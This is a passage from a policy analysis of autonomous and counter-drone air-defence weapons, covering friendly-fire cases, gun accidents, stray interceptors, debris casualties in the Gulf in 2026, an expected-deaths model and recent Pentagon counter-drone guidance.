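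American forces lost another jet in a similar way on 4 December 2026, according to *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026). Central Command's preliminary assessment was that another US aircraft had wrongly targeted the F-16, whose pilot ejected safely. If both accounts are right, pilots using their own eyes, radars and judgement made the same kind of error as the missile crews.

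### Human error and machine error

Missiles killed 880 people on the five airliners described here. On three of those flights, with 292 deaths, the people firing were aiming at a drone, defending against drones or shooting at what they took for a cruise missile. Patriot killed three people because the system wrongly reported missiles. A weapon can therefore kill many people even when its users intend to hit only uncrewed targets. Designers could have foreseen these deaths. Hawley says a senior member of the Army's investigating team told him that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

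The same cases are much weaker evidence that autonomy was to blame. In most of them a person decided to fire, and only the Navy jet in 2003 may have been shot down because a computer fired on its own. The *Vincennes* crew disregarded accurate data and guessed wrong. The total of 880 deaths would be much the same if nobody had ever built an automatic mode, so it is not a count of deaths caused by autonomous weapons.

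These cases don't show that people are worse than machines at deciding when to fire. Commanders have usually kept people in charge of firing, so most of the mistakes involve people. A fair comparison would need the number of engagements and errors in manual and automatic modes under similar conditions, and no such figures are public, even for Patriot. The records also leave out mistakes that were prevented. There is usually no inquiry when an operator notices that a "missile" is really a jet and holds fire, and no report when an automatic system correctly does not fire on an airliner that a frightened crew would have shot down.

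Blame is also hard to divide within a single case. The crew that shot down the Tornado erred by believing the computer, as the Army had taught them to do. Engineers had chosen the computer's broad criteria, and other people had decided to send the battery to war before its communications equipment arrived. Hawley traces the failures to designers and commanders who gave operators whatever tasks the machine could not do, without checking whether a person could do them. Calling such a case "human error" is accurate but of little use to a treaty drafter, because the automation helped cause the error.

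The failures of 2003 were harder to trace than Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests the failures of a fixed-rule system would be. The Defense Science Board wrote that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes, and accounts of White's death still conflict. The errors of a classifier that learned from examples would be even harder to trace, and the older record can't show how often it would be wrong.

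Air defences also save lives, though nobody can count how many with any accuracy. In 2003 Patriot stopped nine missiles and killed three people on its own side. In February 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi missile because of a timing error in its software, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks. One such hit in 2003 would have killed far more people than both friendly-fire incidents combined. The Iraqi missiles of 2003 were fairly slow and might have missed anything important, so Patriot should not be credited with preventing nine such hits. Still, if Iraq had launched many more missiles, a rule that kept the batteries from firing would very likely have led to more deaths than it prevented.

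Hawley, despite his criticism, accepts automatic operation against a saturation attack, when people trying to approve each shot could not keep up. White was not protected by a rule that lets the computer fire at ballistic missiles but requires a person's approval for anything that might be an aircraft. The batteries that killed White were already set up in roughly this way, with the automatic mode on for ballistic missiles. The computer has to classify a track before the rule can apply, and the classification was wrong. Limits on where and when the automatic mode is on do not depend on that classification. If a battery can fire by itself only during an attack, and friendly aircraft stay out of its area during that time, a false track is much less likely to lead a missile to somebody.

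## Interceptors and anti-drone guns that harm people on the ground or nearby

Weapons that shoot down incoming drones or missiles are the easiest counter-materiel weapons to exempt from a ban, because nobody is aboard the target. But they kill people even when they identify the target correctly, because the bullets or missiles they fire and whatever they hit have to land somewhere.

### Accidents with close-in guns

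In October 1989 the crew of the US Navy cargo ship *El Paso* were practising with their Phalanx gun about 80 miles off Norfolk, Virginia. Rounds from the gun hit the assault ship *Iwo Jima*, killing its navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injuring another sailor. According to the usual account, the gun had hit its target, a drone, and then fired again at the falling wreckage while the *Iwo Jima* was in the line of fire.

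A Phalanx gun on the frigate *Jarrett* hit another American ship, the battleship *Missouri*, off Kuwait on 25 February 1991. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, the gun was in automatic mode when it fired a short burst at chaff, radar-reflecting material that the *Missouri* had released to confuse Iraqi missiles. About four rounds struck the *Missouri*, two to three miles away. One went through a thin bulkhead and a guest berth, but nobody was in the way.

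The Department of Defense attributes the burst to a malfunction and says it happened during an attack in which a British warship shot down an Iraqi missile. Parken (2023), in *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, says it happened later that day, during a false alarm that began when another British ship mistook smoke from a burning oil well for a sign of a missile launch. If Parken's more detailed account is right, there was no missile to stop. "Malfunction" may also be the wrong word, because chaff is meant to look like a target on radar and the crew had set the gun to fire at targets.

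On 4 June 1996 a Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* shot down an American A-6 attack jet during an exercise in the Pacific. The jet was towing a target for the gun, but the ship's crew locked on to the jet, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. Both aviators ejected and survived. Officials first suspected a mechanical failure and later blamed human error. American officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind the jet, while a Japanese official said the cable was 100 metres long, a distance the jet would cover in little more than half a second.

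The deadliest accident happened on 12 October 2007 at Lohatla, a South African army training centre, where a 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15. The inquiry found a mechanical fault, though early press coverage, such as The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007), had raised the possibility of a software glitch.

*M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007), a statement to parliament by the defence minister, describes an accident involving eight guns that stood in a row, 20 metres apart, firing at ground targets. The crews had set the guns to manual, a mode in which they clamp the barrels in position. Technicians had just repaired a stoppage in the gun at the right-hand end. When its crew resumed firing, it swung left and fired 15 to 20 rounds along the row in under a second.

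The board of inquiry found that the connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken, according to Semono (2008), in *Lekota*. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa about a pin failure in another country. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reports that the police also ruled out software. Engelbrecht quotes Richard Young, a defence computing expert, who suspected negligence because the end-stops that should have kept the gun within its arc were apparently missing.

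The Lohatla gun was not choosing its own targets, so the accident is not evidence against autonomous weapons. It may count slightly in favour of automation, because in the gun's electric mode a computer keeps the barrels within set boundaries.

These four accidents killed ten people, although nobody was trying to hit a person. The *Jarrett*'s gun is the only one that clearly opened fire by itself at something its crew had not chosen, and it hurt no one. Somebody was in the line of fire in every case. Keeping ships apart and fitting end-stops would reduce that danger whether a person or a computer fires the gun. The US Army's land-based version of the Phalanx also fires rounds that explode in the air if they miss, so that fewer whole bullets fall on people below.

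### Interceptors that go astray

Air-defence missiles fly much further than bullets, and a stray one can land in another country. On 15 November 2022, during a large Russian missile attack on Ukraine, a missile hit a grain facility in the Polish village of Przewodów and killed two men. Early reports that the missile was Russian raised fears of a war between Russia and NATO. Polish and NATO leaders soon concluded that it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile, though NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said Russia bore the ultimate responsibility because it had launched the attack.

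A worse case probably occurred on 6 September 2023, when a missile struck a market in the Ukrainian city of Kostiantynivka and killed at least 15 people. Ukraine blamed Russia. The New York Times examined fragments, video and witness accounts, and concluded that the missile was probably a Ukrainian Buk interceptor that had gone off course. It is unclear what its crew was aiming at.

On 9 March 2026, during Iran's attacks on Gulf states that host American forces, an explosion damaged homes in the Mahazza neighbourhood of Sitra, an island in Bahrain. *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain* (Lewis, Duitsman and Lair, 2026) examines a video of a Patriot launch and pictures of the damage. The first interceptor had left a steep exhaust trail, but the second flew much lower, towards the north-west, and disappeared behind a building 1.3 seconds before a bright flash. Lewis and colleagues judged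 "with moderate-to-high confidence" that an American-operated interceptor had passed over the neighbourhood. They found no Iranian drone debris and concluded that the interceptor had caused most of the damage by exploding at low altitude.

### What falls after a successful interception

Most of the reported deaths in the United Arab Emirates involved successful interceptions. On 17 March 2026, debris killed Ismail Salim Khan, a 47-year-old grandfather from Pakistan, in the Baniyas area of Abu Dhabi, according to Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties. Oman Observer's *Missile debris kills one in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that debris injured two medical staff in Kuwait the same day. On 26 March, debris from another interception killed an Indian and a Pakistani on Sweihan Road in Abu Dhabi and injured three other people. On 1 April, debris killed a Bangladeshi man on a farm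 in Fujairah, according to MEED's *One killed and one injured in drone attacks on the UAE* (2026).

The attacks and injuries continued in June, when debris from Iranian drones set vehicles on fire in Bahrain, damaged houses and slightly injured an 11-year-old girl, according to Xinhua's *Child injured, houses damaged in Bahrain in intercepted Iranian attack* (2026).

"Falling debris" can mean pieces of the interceptor or wreckage of the attacking weapon, perhaps with a live warhead. Officials may also use the term for a direct hit, since a government would rather report a successful interception that caused accidental harm than a failed one. In Kyiv on 1 June 2023, what officials described as debris from an intercepted missile killed three people, including a nine-year-old girl, outside a clinic whose shelter was locked. That description may well be correct, but in most such cases outsiders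 have only the officials' account.

Governments can be just as reluctant to admit that their own defences were involved. In January 2023, a Russian missile destroyed part of an apartment block in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro and killed more than 40 people. Oleksiy Arestovych, a presidential adviser, suggested that Ukrainian air defences had knocked it off course. The air force replied that it had no weapon that could shoot down that type of missile, and Arestovych withdrew the remark and resigned.

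There is no good count of how often casualty records mix up these causes, but the Emirati figures show that it happens. Gulf News reported 11 deaths "from missile and UAV debris" by 26 March. The National (2026) gave the same total for the whole war, including two military pilots who died in a helicopter accident and a contractor killed in Bahrain. Debris in the UAE therefore killed at most eight of the 11.

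Airwars keeps a careful database but has trouble classifying deaths from debris. It changed the code for Khan's death from one beginning with "IR" to one beginning with "DEB", apparently to separate debris from direct Iranian strikes. In late June, its entry for the Sweihan Road deaths still had an "IR" code. Neither kind of code shows whether debris came from an interceptor or its target.

An effect-based test needs to distinguish harm from an interceptor's fragments from harm from the drone it hits. The fragments fall only because somebody fired the interceptor, while the drone would have come down anyway, probably with its warhead intact, but somewhere else. The drone that killed the man on the farm in Fujairah was probably not heading for the farm. Interception often shifts the danger from people near the target to people under the flight path, so even a good decision to intercept can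 kill someone who would otherwise have lived.

### Deaths caused and deaths prevented

By 26 March the UAE had intercepted 372 ballistic missiles, 15 cruise missiles and 1,826 drones, according to Gulf News. Debris killed at most eight people, or no more than one for every 277 interceptions. This average includes interceptions over sea and desert as well as over towns, so the risk over a crowded district must be higher.

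Nobody has published a comparable figure for deaths per weapon that gets through, so a comparison has to use invented numbers. Suppose an armed drone is flying towards a city, and make these assumptions:

- If it reaches the city, it kills two people on average.
- Each shot at it has a 90 percent chance of bringing it down.
- Its wreckage kills 0.1 people on average over the city and 0.001 over farmland.
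- The interceptor itself kills 0.02 people per shot over the city and 0.0002 over farmland, whether or not it hits.

The figure for wreckage over the city is deliberately pessimistic, at more than 25 times the highest rate that the Emirati numbers allow.

| Decision | Calculation | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | 2 | 2 |
| Fire once, over the city | (0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 2) + 0.02 | 0.31 |
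| Fire once, over farmland | (0.9 × 0.001) + (0.1 × 2) + 0.0002 | 0.20 |
| Fire over farmland and, after a miss, again over the city | (0.9 × 0.001) + 0.0002 + (0.1 × 0.31) | 0.03 |

Even firing over the city prevents more than four-fifths of the expected deaths. If 100 such drones attacked, about 200 people would die if nobody fired at them, and about 31 would die if the defenders fired over the city. Wreckage and interceptors would kill 11 of the 31, and drones that the defenders missed would kill the other 20.

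Moving the interception to farmland prevents almost all of the 11 deaths but none of the 20. Firing early helps more by leaving time for a second shot. This is also the best argument for automation here, because a computer may be ready to fire while a crew is still discussing what it has seen. But a gun that fires at the first opportunity may hit the drone over a suburb when, ten seconds later, it would have been over a river. Programmers can enter such places into the software beforehand, whereas a person under pressure may forget them.

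The answer changes if the drone might be harmless. Let *q* be the chance that it is really attacking, and assume that a harmless drone kills nobody if left alone but that its wreckage is as dangerous as an attacking drone's. Not firing then leads to 2*q* expected deaths. Firing once over the city leads to 0.11 + 0.2*q*, since the wreckage and the interceptor pose the same risk whether or not the drone is attacking. The two are equal when *q* is about 6 percent, and below that, firing causes more deaths on average than it prevents.

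In Kyiv during a Russian raid, almost every unidentified drone is an attack, so the defenders are far above the threshold. Over an American town in peacetime, most stray drones probably belong to hobbyists or photographers. A small camera drone would do less damage when it fell, which lowers the threshold. Still, the same gun, hitting the same kind of uncrewed machine with the same accuracy, can save many lives in one place and kill people in another.

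### Counter-drone weapons in use

Counter-drone weapons include jammers, nets, guns, lasers, missiles and small drones that ram other drones. Most of them search for and track targets automatically, and often aim automatically too. It is usually harder to find out whether they also fire by themselves.

The land-based Phalanx can choose and fire at targets by itself. The SMASH 2000L, a rifle sight that American airmen trained with in May 2026, is not an autonomous weapon, because a soldier picks the drone and holds the trigger, and the sight only releases the shot when the rifle is lined up. The Bullfrog, a machine-gun turret from the American company Allen Control Systems, falls between the two. It finds and tracks small drones with cameras. Its makers have said that it could work without a human but that a person approves the shots, so human supervision of the gun may depend only on policy.

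News coverage seldom makes this clear. Vincent describes Anduril's Lattice, which the US military used in a September exercise, as "autonomous command-and-control software". The phrase could mean that the software connects sensors to weapons, recommends a shot, or fires.

### The Pentagon's November guidance

Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 5 November 2026 is mainly about how quickly officials approve these weapons. It corrects a version dated 28 September, which was meant to reduce delays over radio frequencies and safety reviews, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). The correction is minor; according to Vincent, it removes references to a particular lawyer's post and changes who receives completed legal reviews.

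*Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), a summary from the department, sets out the main rules of the September version:

- Officials must record the reasons for refusing a request and send them to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone office.
- If an official doesn't act within 30 days, the person who made the request notifies the office of the Secretary of War.
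- Once a weapon has had a safety review, the armed services may not order another for the same set-up and use case unless something important has changed and made it riskier.
- Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need.
- Officials should use temporary or conditional approvals where testing supports a low or manageable risk.

The memo does not change the rules for using counter-drone weapons and does not authorise anyone to compromise public safety. Many of its rules are sensible. Repeating an identical safety test wastes time, and delay is a risk if drones are attacking a base.

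The rule on safety reviews depends heavily on what officials count as the same "use case". In the example above, wreckage was 100 times deadlier over the city than over farmland. If a gun passes its review for a desert base and officials treat a base beside a housing estate as the same use, the difference in risk may go unchecked. The memo also creates uneven incentives. An official who refuses a request has to explain the refusal to the task force, while the department's summary mentions no similar requirement for approvals.

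Separate guidance that Hegseth signed in December 2025 sets the rules on when to fire. It lets commanders at American bases act against drones beyond the fence line, according to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*. It counts unauthorised surveillance as a threat, and the department "intentionally did not provide overly prescriptive engagement criteria". Commanders had 60 days to write procedures for their own bases.

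A drone that is only taking pictures is unlikely to kill anyone, so shooting it down over the houses outside a base would probably raise the expected number of deaths, even though local commanders know their surroundings better than officials in Washington. There may still be good reasons to stop it, such as protecting secrets, but they differ from the usual justification for an automatic defence, which is that people will die if it waits.

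### Airports and public events

At an airport, passenger aircraft fly low and close to the weapon's intended targets. If each shot also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing down an airliner with 150 people aboard, that would add 0.15 expected deaths, more than the wreckage and the interceptor combined. The threshold for firing would rise from about 6 percent to about 14 percent. But a drone in the path of an airliner could also kill far more than two people, which would lower the threshold again. Sensors that show where the drone is going are therefore very useful.

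Jamming a drone involves no bullets, but it can disrupt the radar, communications and satellite navigation of passing airliners (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*). Under an agreement that five US departments announced on 9 November, the Federal Aviation Administration will assess the risks of proposed counter-drone systems and may restrict airspace if it thinks the precautions are inadequate. The departments did not publish the agreement's text. Hegseth said work on the southern border had shown that lasers and other new defences could operate safely alongside civilian aviation.

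Closing the airspace protects aircraft in flight but not people on the ground. When the defenders of Abu Dhabi's Zayed International Airport intercepted a drone, its debris killed one person and injured seven others, according to TradeArabia. Passengers waiting on the tarmac lack the protection of a terminal roof and are close to aircraft full of fuel.

At a stadium or a parade, tens of thousands of people may stand close together in the open, so even a small piece of wreckage is likely to hit someone. Devin Kowalski of the FBI told reporters that a drone dropping something harmless could start a stampede. An explosion or gunfire overhead could do the same. American forces have little publicly known experience in such settings. Vincent (2026), in *Northcom’s next counter-drone demo will be its first in an urban area*, reported in September that the command that defends the United States had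 not yet held a counter-drone demonstration in a city.

The safest way to stop a drone over a crowd is usually to take over its radio link and land it somewhere empty. This should work against careless hobbyists and many simple attacks, but not against a drone that steers itself without a radio link, like the one without an antenna that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Guards would need to stop such a drone physically, preferably before it reached the crowd. That requires sensors and weapons well outside the venue, and empty ground below the point where they intercept it.
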